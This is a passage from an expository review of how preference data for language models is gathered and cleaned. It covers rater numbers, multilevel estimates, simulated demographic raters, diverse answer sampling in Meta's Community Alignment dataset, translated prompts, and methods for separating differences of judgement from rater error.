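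Like Maurer and colleagues, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests using more raters where people are likely to disagree. If 95% of a group would give an item the same label, about 18 raters are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, compared with 96 if the group is evenly split. But it is hard to know beforehand which items will divide people. In that study, predictions made from the text alone were moderately correlated with the actual disagreement, but the models often underestimated it on the items that most need extra raters, where raters took opposite sides.

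### Sharing information between groups

Multilevel models can reduce the number of raters needed. They estimate each group's opinion partly from its own raters and partly from everyone else's, and rely more on the group's own raters when there are more of them. In a simple version:

estimate = b × (group's own average) + (1 − b) × (overall average), where b = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of raters in the group, σ² is the variance between raters within a group and τ² is the variance between groups. Suppose half of all raters prefer answer 1, but eight of the ten raters in one group do. If σ² is 0.25 and groups typically differ by about 10 points, so that τ² is 0.01, then b is 10/35, or 0.29. The estimate for the group is 59% rather than 80%, because eight out of ten could easily be luck. If the group had 100 raters and 80% of them preferred answer 1, b would be 0.8 and the estimate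 would be 74%.

A model that pulls a small group's estimate toward the overall average usually makes the estimates more accurate overall. But if 80% of the group really do prefer answer 1, the model removes most of the group's difference from everyone else. The distortion is greatest for small groups with unusual views, which are often the reason a developer wanted a diverse pool.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to HUMAINE, a public comparison of language models. It extends a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows ties, adjusting each model's baseline score for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. The votes of an older Black Democrat therefore help to estimate how older people, Black people and Democrats each judge a model. The researchers then weight the groups by their census shares, so a group's influence doesn't depend on how many votes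 it cast.

Sharing information matters here because some groups cast far more votes than others. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE votes on 15 models. The largest of its four ethnic groups cast 14,266 votes and the smallest cast 1,392. With 105 possible pairs of models, that averages about 136 votes per pair for the largest group and 13 for the smallest.

Adding separate adjustments for age and race assumes that being young has the same effect for Black and White raters. That assumption can fail, as the unusually high agreement among young Black raters in DIVE suggests. A multilevel model can also include combinations of characteristics, but it then needs more raters to estimate their effects.

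### Simulated raters

If a developer can't recruit enough people from a group, it could give a language model a demographic profile and have it rate answers as someone from that group would. *From Fallback to Frontline* supports this approach, arguing that under common conditions, models can predict a group's overall opinion better than human raters can, even raters who belong to the group, partly because the models' predictions vary less.

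The argument is statistically sound. On an item that splits the group evenly, the share of five random raters who choose a given answer will typically be off by 22 points, and the share of 100 raters by 5 points. A model that was always off by 10 points would be more accurate than five raters and as accurate as 25. But running the model again wouldn't reduce its error, and the developer can't find out how large that error is without asking real people from the group.

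Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini measured such errors for 23 models with downloadable weights in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026). They used about 43,000 human ratings, on a five-point scale, of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. Each model gave a probability to every point on the scale, and they compared these probabilities with the distribution of a group's ratings. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

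With no profile, the models generally matched White, college-educated raters best, so a model without a profile isn't a neutral rater. Adding a profile helped nearly all the models trained only to predict text. It made little difference on average for the 12 models trained further to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, though it improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. Telling these models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from the group's real ratings.

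The table shows why for models trained to follow instructions. It compares how far a group's ratings differed from the average rater's with how far the profile changed the models' ratings, with all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference from average | Shift from adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
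| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models overstated the difference for Black raters, showed one for women that didn't exist, and reversed its direction for Asian raters. Larger models generally matched people better, but profiles helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

The human figures are also uncertain because the offensiveness ratings come from Pei and Jurgens's data, where Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that a few strict raters may account for much of the 0.052. The models still failed to reproduce the ratings of the people in the data, but the size of that failure may not hold for Black Americans in general.

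More detailed profiles aren't necessarily better. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available characteristics on five models and five tasks, and measured agreement with human raters using a version of Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. On toxicity, the best result came from Mistral-7B, whose agreement rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. The full profile of eight characteristics was never the best. On politeness, mentioning race cut one model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and another's from 0.244 to 0.101.

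Eight characteristics can be combined into 255 different profiles, so the best-performing profile will look good partly by luck. A developer would also have to know beforehand which profile to use. The characteristics that best explained differences among the human raters weren't reliably the ones that helped the models.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong. Lai and colleagues found that when models chose a label no human rater had given, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. All three studies used fairly small models, with at most 70 billion parameters and often fewer than ten billion. Today's strongest models may do better, but these results give no evidence that they do.

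A developer can test a model against human labels before relying on it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose having at least three people label 50 to 100 items, then checking whether the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater, for example by agreeing as closely with the majority. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to datasets where each person labelled only a few items. In its simulations, models that were worse than the human raters passed less than 5% of the time.

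Passing the test shows only that the model can stand in for people like those who labeled data for it. If they were all British, the result doesn't show how well the model predicts Kenyans' labels. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that takes more account of minority opinions, but it also needs labels from people who hold those opinions, so a developer would have to recruit some Kenyan raters before using a model in their place.

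## Choosing prompts and answers that let preferences show

A developer can recruit a representative pool and still collect narrow data, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. Raters who prefer the religious reply can't choose it if the model that supplies the answers never writes one.

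Suppose 40% of raters would pick a religious reply whenever they saw one, but only 15% of the sets of answers contain one. Raters will then pick a religious reply 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.15). The 85% of sets without a religious reply don't show who wanted one, and neither better recruitment nor weighting can fix this.

### A survey in five countries

The Meta team first checked whether models' answers are narrower than people's preferences. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride) to secular-rational values, which prioritize reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values to self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical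 security, and are associated with low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values stress the environment, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

The survey had 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother. For each prompt, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote answers reflecting different values. The researchers picked three, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced, and added the model's ordinary answer as a fourth option. About 70% of the prompts used the two dimensions above, and the rest covered gender roles or individualism.

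The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose one of the four answers to each. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and half of the Indian participants read it in English.

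A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. People within each country differed widely, but the spread of scores looked similar in all five countries. A developer using these everyday prompts would therefore find most of the variety in values within any one country.

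The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned to either side of the balanced answer. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models.

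The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch because it leaves out every case in which a person chose the ordinary Llama answer. People chose that answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. The ordinary answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including these choices moves people's scores closer to the models', though many people in every country still score on the survival side. The scales also differ slightly. A model's answer could score 1 for being a little more secular than the balanced answer, while a person had to choose the clearly secular one.

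### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Developers usually get several answers to a prompt by running a model several times with some randomness. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a score, z. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often it picks lower-scoring tokens:

probability of a token ∝ e^(z/T)

Suppose a reply about a loss could open with either of two words, and the one that leads to a religious reply scores three points lower. The probability of choosing that word is 0.2% at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7% at 1 and 18% at 2. But a higher temperature also makes unlikely words more probable throughout the reply, and the text tends to become incoherent. At ordinary temperatures, much of the randomness affects only the wording. For example, "Healing takes time" might become "give yourself time to heal", which expresses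 the same values.

The Meta team compared temperatures from zero to one and found that raising the temperature didn't steadily widen the range of values. At a temperature of 1, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. If the chance were the same for every model and prompt, 15% would mean that about 4% of single answers were traditional, and a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting one. The number needed would actually be higher, because some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

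Other studies measure variety by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar the lists are, with 1 as the maximum. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8. Even at a temperature of 2, with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

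Those numbers are less alarming than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, which makes them similar whatever they say. Pairs that expressed different ideas still exceeded 0.8 similarity between 20% and 32% of the time. When the researchers asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus.

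A comparison with human answers is therefore more useful. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compared answers from 23 models with downloadable weights to answers that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant, in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.66 between answers from two people, 0.75 between answers from two models and 0.86 between two answers from the same model. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but answers from two models were still more alike than answers from two people in every language except Basque. This is good evidence that models write more uniformly than people do, though two texts can differ in many ways and still express the same values.

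Human feedback may contribute to the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour the more conventional of two equally correct answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on written examples preserved variety, while DPO reduced it. If a developer then uses the trained model to write the next round of answers, raters will have fewer unusual ones to choose from. But the loss isn't inevitable, as some models in the fine-tuning study produced more variety than the data they were meant to match.

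### Negatively correlated sampling

To fix this, the Meta team generates the answers together, so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling, and a short instruction is enough to produce it: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The rest of the prompt only tells the model how to mark where each answer begins. Because the model writes all four answers in a single output, it can make each one differ from those before it.

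With this prompt, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt doesn't mention either kind of value, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did by default.

For example, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" in four separate runs, and each time it began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested that procrastination might be a sign that the user needed a break or company. Another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working on it for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity.

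Asking for variety doesn't always produce new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for more original metaphors. All five made the texts less similar, but the strongest prompts didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas, and more answers became too obscure to classify. Developers should therefore check for the kind of variety they want, as the Meta team did by counting traditional and survival answers.

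The method also relies on the model's version of a traditional answer, and a religious reader might find its attempt at a comforting reply stilted. People can help correct this by describing the answer they want when none of the options suits them, as the Meta team let participants do in a pilot with about 200 people per country.

Contrasting answers can also lower agreement among raters, because they reveal differences between groups that similar answers hide. A developer that judged its data by agreement alone might therefore prefer two secular answers about the loss, which would show almost nothing about how religious and secular raters differ.

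### Training on each kind of data

To test whether more varied answers help a model learn, the Meta team took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers. One came from repeated runs of a single Llama model, one was PRISM's original set from 21 models, and the third came from the same Llama model using negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o then judged the answers in place of the raters, choosing the one that best expressed each of the four values.

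The researchers used the choices to steer two Llama models in four ways: putting ten examples in the prompt, training the model to imitate the chosen answers, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the judge compares the model's new answers with those in the dataset. The same judge then compared each steered model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change. The table averages the win rates over the four values and two models.

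| Method | One model, repeated runs | 21 models | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Imitating chosen answers | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

For the three methods that train the model, most individual win rates rose from near 50% to between 70% and 90%. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, probably because the original models already leaned towards them. PRISM's original answers worked better in only one case, an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with ten examples (49% against 43%).

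This is strong evidence that near-identical answers can prevent a model from learning even a perfectly consistent preference. If 4% of answers are traditional, only about 8% of random pairs contain exactly one traditional answer. In the other 92%, the rater has to choose based on something else.

The experiment is weaker evidence about pleasing people. The judge matched hand labels only 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Using the same judge for training and testing is a fair way to check whether the data contains a learnable signal, as the researchers argue. But the judge compared answers only on traits such as how traditional they were, not on overall quality, so a clumsy, preachy answer could beat a kind and useful one. Real raters also care about accuracy and clarity, and they don't all want the same thing.

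The two dimensions also leave out a lot, such as humour, formality and how directly to give bad news. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the method helps models learn other kinds of preference.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The team used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, in two rounds in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. A labelling company paid the raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

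At each turn, raters chose among four answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with instructions to rely only on their own opinion. In the first turn, three of the answers were generated with negatively correlated sampling, and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. Raters also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. These explanations may show whether a rater liked an answer for its values or for another reason, such as its length.

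Raters judged some shared prompts and wrote others themselves. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether people disagree about the same prompt. But with only ten raters, the margin of error for an evenly split question is about 31 percentage points.

The raters were less representative than the survey's participants. Those in every country were highly educated, and in India 69% were men. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Raters also needed some English to read the instructions and to write explanations that the company could check. The researchers marked out a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education. With only five countries, the study also left out most of the world, including all of Africa and East Asia.

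### Where prompts come from

The choice of prompts can also hide preferences. For the shared part of Community Alignment, Llama generated 1,146 prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. The researchers had told the model to avoid politics, hate speech, human rights, and mental or emotional health. This rule is understandable for a public dataset, but these are some of the subjects on which people differ most, and it would probably exclude the message about a loss. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts.

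A list that starts in English also tends to miss questions that people ask only in India or Brazil. Prompts that raters write themselves can include those questions, but they make groups harder to compare, as in PRISM. Using both kinds, as Community Alignment does, lets researchers compare people on the same prompts and keep the local questions.

Changing a prompt's language can change the answers too. In the Meta survey, the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, but some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. When the team asked a small Llama model for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, the English version praised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi one stressed free access and saving time. These results call for some caution because an AI judge scored the answers. The judge was about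 equally accurate in all five languages, but *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that AI judges changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts when the language of a comparison changed.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for local questions. It started from questions that native speakers had written for an earlier project, but only 457 of the 14,210 in Arabic concerned culture, so prompts written by local people are often not about local topics. To fill the gaps, students living abroad searched for posts about culture shock and wrote questions about customs that people at home take for granted. The dataset has 3,490 questions on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with native speakers' ratings of the answers.

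Training on these ratings raised the average score of Gemma2-9B, a Google model, from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese ones. Mistral-7B, which started lower, hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese. CARE also worked better than general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many examples, some of them translations from English. But unlike the general datasets, CARE was about culture, as were the tests, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from local writing and how much from the relevant topic.

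CARE's raters agreed closely, with an alpha between 0.84 and 0.92. Many questions were about customs that a local person would know, and the responses came from nine models of very different ability, so some answers were plainly better. Only nine people supplied the main ratings, two of them Chinese and two Arab, so the data can't show how opinion varies within each culture.

Translation can also give raters an irrelevant reason to prefer one answer. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) describes a dataset that paired answers translated from English with answers that a model had written directly in the target language. The translated answer was ranked worse 91% of the time. The two kinds of answers came from models of differing ability, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model trained on such pairs will learn to avoid awkward translation but will learn little about local values.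 In *The Art of Asking* (2025), German and Spanish evaluators compared a model trained on culturally adapted prompts with one trained on plain translations. When they preferred the first model, they most often faulted the second for its grammar and fluency.

Translated data isn't always worse. *SambaLingo* (2024) trained one Russian model on machine-translated preference data and another on conversations that people had written in Russian, and the model trained on translations won 50.5% of their comparisons. The datasets also differed in quality and variety, so this doesn't show that translation is harmless, but it suggests that machine translation can be good enough for general helpfulness. It is riskier for questions like the one about a loss, because even a perfect translation of both replies may not include the one a local person would have wanted.

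## Telling differences of judgement from rater error

When raters label the same item differently, the labels alone don't show why. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble. A rater may not have followed the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, or the item may contain too little information to settle the label. The question may also depend on personal values, or the label may come from the wrong kind of rater, such as an AI model when the developer wants human preferences.

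Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as rater error and rejected large numbers of raters without paying them. If the question was unclear, replacement raters would have had the same trouble with it.

To find out why raters disagree, a developer can check the item first, then the instructions, then whether each rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again, and finally whether answers differ between groups. The order matters because an item with a missing paragraph can make careful raters seem careless, and a few raters who are careless can make it look as if their whole group judges differently.

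| Check | Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the disputed items | Something needed for the label is missing | Faulty item | Repair or drop it |
| Clarify the instructions and relabel a sample | Agreement rises sharply | Unclear instructions | Relabel with the new wording |
| Show raters some items twice | They contradict themselves | Carelessness or no settled view | Check their attention, then retrain them or rely less on their labels |
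| Compare agreement within and between groups | Raters repeat themselves and agree more within their group | Difference between groups | Keep the labels and record the groups |
| Compare agreement within and between groups | Raters repeat themselves, but groups make no difference | Personal differences | Keep the labels |

### Items and instructions

Preparing an item for raters can remove information they need to judge it. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees wanted workers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Stripping out the web code would make the text easier to read, but would also remove bold type and font sizes, which affect how clear the terms are.

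Testing the instructions takes more care, because raters may agree more under new wording even if they had understood the old wording. In Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, a detailed guide raised agreement by replacing raters' opinions with a rule. A developer who wants opinions should therefore also ask a few raters whether the new wording matches how they had understood the question.

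In preference comparisons, the user's prompt itself can be unclear. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two public datasets made up mainly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

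The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories. The table gives the most common ones as shares of the diverging pairs. A pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
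|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

For example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other displayed a command prompt and waited, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

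More than 75% of the disagreements involved style or an underspecified request, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater error. They show convincingly that raters had something to disagree about, but their evidence that this caused the disagreements is weaker. They inferred the causes from existing data and collected no new judgements. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a difference in style can be present even when the disagreement came from an error, and none of the ten categories covers a rater who clicked without reading. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58).

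The format of the question also affects which items look contentious. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of answers in two formats, with two students per pair. In one format, students scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

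Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, but raters mostly disagreed on different items in each. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (the same items). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on how the task is set up than on the items themselves.

Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation for part of this. When the researchers converted scores into preferences, a student's preference matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time. Two different students agreed 54% of the time when both gave scores and 59% when both made choices. Students agreed with themselves across formats hardly more often than they agreed with each other within one. Some of the mismatch between formats may be ordinary inconsistency, which would also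 change which items looked disputed. The study can't separate inconsistency from the effect of the format, because nobody used the same format twice.

### Attention and timing

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will answer correctly. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared written answers with spoken ones and reported failure rates of 9.4% for text and 13.2% for audio, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 preference judgements because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

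Timing also helps identify rater error, but the limits have to suit the task. Audio comparisons took an average of 136 seconds and text comparisons 79, so a minimum time based on one format would be wrong for the other. Long runs of the same label are another warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three native speakers of Setswana who judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Two drifted into such runs, apparently labelling without paying attention.

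That study also suggests that very high agreement is worth investigating. Kappa was 0.98 when raters labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Raters may apply a more similar standard when they work at the same time, or they may be discussing their answers.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. A rater who keeps returning to both answers probably finds the choice difficult, so this hesitation shouldn't count as carelessness.

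### Whether raters repeat themselves

A rater can pass every attention check and still answer hard questions almost at random. Researchers can measure this directly by showing the rater some of the same items again, after enough time to forget them.

Suppose every rater who compares the two answers about grief has an 80% chance of picking answer 1, depending on their mood. Two raters then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Now suppose instead that 80% of raters always pick answer 1 and 20% always pick answer 2. Two raters chosen at random still agree 68% of the time. The two cases differ when raters see the item twice, because raters in the first case repeat their choice only 68% of the time, while raters in the second always do.

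The earlier formula for mixing groups also covers this case, if each rater counts as a group of one:

agreement between raters = average self-agreement − 2 × variance of p between raters

Here p is a rater's probability of choosing answer 1. The variance of p is 0 among the moody raters and 0.16 among the settled ones, which accounts for the gap of 32 percentage points between the settled raters' self-agreement and their agreement with each other. If raters agree with each other about as often as with themselves, inconsistency explains their disagreement. A large gap means they have lasting differences.

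In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue for measuring self-agreement alongside agreement between raters. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported self-agreement, and one of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever tried to measure it.

When researchers do measure raters' consistency with themselves, it can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, that is the rate we would expect if each person gave their usual answer 80% of the time. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs where a rater had found one answer much better.

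Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in PRISM and found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same model's answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive.

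These categories are the researchers' interpretations. PRISM participants usually scored several answers together, so they may have given a plain greeting a lower score when it appeared beside a warmer one. The 44 cases also don't show how common such inconsistency is, because the team selected cases with large differences.

Rewording an item tests whether raters respond to its meaning or its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The prompts in one pair weren't quite equivalent, though, because only one of them ruled out exploiting the security flaws it asked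 about.

For routine projects, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If the pass mark is 15 matches out of 20, a rater who chooses between two answers at random has a 2% chance of passing, and one who repeats their choices 90% of the time has a 99% chance. Twenty repeats are too few to distinguish a rater with 75% self-agreement from one with 85%.

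If a developer tests a rater's consistency by showing the same two answers twice, it should swap their positions the second time. Otherwise, someone who always clicks the answer on the left would get a perfect score. Raters can also change their minds for good reasons. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one rater score some images again after six months, and the two sets of scores agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54). The researchers think the rater had become better at spotting errors in how the images represented the community.

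Repetition also can't detect a mistake that a rater makes every time. If all raters share the mistake, comparing raters won't reveal it either. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this for an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. Under their assumptions, votes can show how much more one rater favours long answers than another, but not whether raters share a bias towards length or length really makes the answers better.

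### Written reasons

A rater's short explanation can show whether an unusual label is a mistake. *VariErr NLI*, by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, and legitimate variation as different labels given for valid reasons. Raters decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their labels, then assessed the explanations in a second round.

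The same test would work for the answers about grief. A rater who writes "It suggests leaving work, and the user asked about a holiday" has misread the text. "In my family, we would expect relatives to come first" is a valid reason to prefer the answer about staying close to family, even if few other raters share it. But whoever checks the reasons needs to know the customs involved well enough to recognise a valid one. Writing reasons also takes time, and some workers may have a chatbot write them, so it makes sense to ask for them mainly on disputed items.

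### Whether disagreement follows group lines

If each rater labels the same item the same way each time but raters disagree with one another, the developer can check whether the disagreement is related to raters' groups. GRASP (Group Associations in Perspectives) is a set of measures for this. Its group association index divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

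To see whether chance could explain the result, the developer randomly reassigns raters to groups of the same sizes many times and recalculates the measures each time. If the real index is higher than nearly all the random ones, group membership probably matters.

Pandita and colleagues used GRASP in their study of US political groups. In one dataset, of comments on cable news videos, the index was 0.90 for Republicans as a whole but 1.43 for Republican women, the highest of any group. But agreement among Republican women was only 0.17, compared with 0.12 between them and everyone else, so members of a group with a high index can still often disagree with each other.

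A high index doesn't prove that raters' values differ either. If all the Portuguese-speaking raters worked from the same bad translation, they might agree with each other more than with anyone else, so the developer needs to check the instructions in each language first.

### Agreement with the majority

Many quality checks score raters by how often they agree with everyone else. This can remove careful people, as can screening applicants for agreement with researchers. Suppose that on 30% of items, group A agrees with the majority 90% of the time and group B does so 20% of the time. On the other 70% of items, both groups agree with the majority 95% of the time.

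Group A: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 93.5%
Group B: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 72.5%

A developer who drops everyone below 80% will keep group A and lose group B. If each rater labels 100 items, fewer than one in 100 members of group B will pass. Yet group B is as accurate as group A on the items where the groups have no reason to differ.

The clean-up will also look like a success. If group B was 30% of the pool, removing it raises pairwise agreement on the contested items from 57% to 82%, but the remaining labels represent only group A.

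Unlike a fixed cut-off, the CrowdTruth measures score raters, items and labels together, so disagreeing about an ambiguous item counts less against a rater. But raters who agree with others still get higher scores. Pandita and colleagues removed every rater who scored below 0.1 out of 1. In the cable news data, this removed similar numbers from each political group. In the toxicity data, it removed 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents.

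Removing those 12 people raised Republicans' agreement with each other from 0.185 to 0.307 and their group association index from 0.78 to 1.12, so they no longer agreed more with outsiders than with each other. The 12 may have been careless or held unusual views, and CrowdTruth scores can't show which. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that the method is designed to remove disagreement.

Statistical models of rater reliability can also treat differences of judgement as errors. The best known, the Dawid-Skene model from 1979, assumes that each item has one true label and each rater has a fixed tendency to make errors. It starts from something like a majority vote, estimates how often each rater is right, works out the labels again with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats until the results settle.

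In a simple version with two equally common labels, a rater who is right with probability q gets a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.67 for group A and 0.97 for group B. Suppose two members of group A give a contested item one label and three members of group B give it the other. Group B wins a majority vote by three to two, but group A wins the weighted vote by 5.3 to 2.9. The new label then makes group B look even less reliable in the next round.

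*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, split 80/20 between two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene and four other methods, including majority voting, stayed accurate for the larger group but got worse at recovering the smaller group's view. This was unavoidable because each method gave one output per item and there were only two possible labels, so when the groups disagreed, the label that was right for one was wrong for the other.

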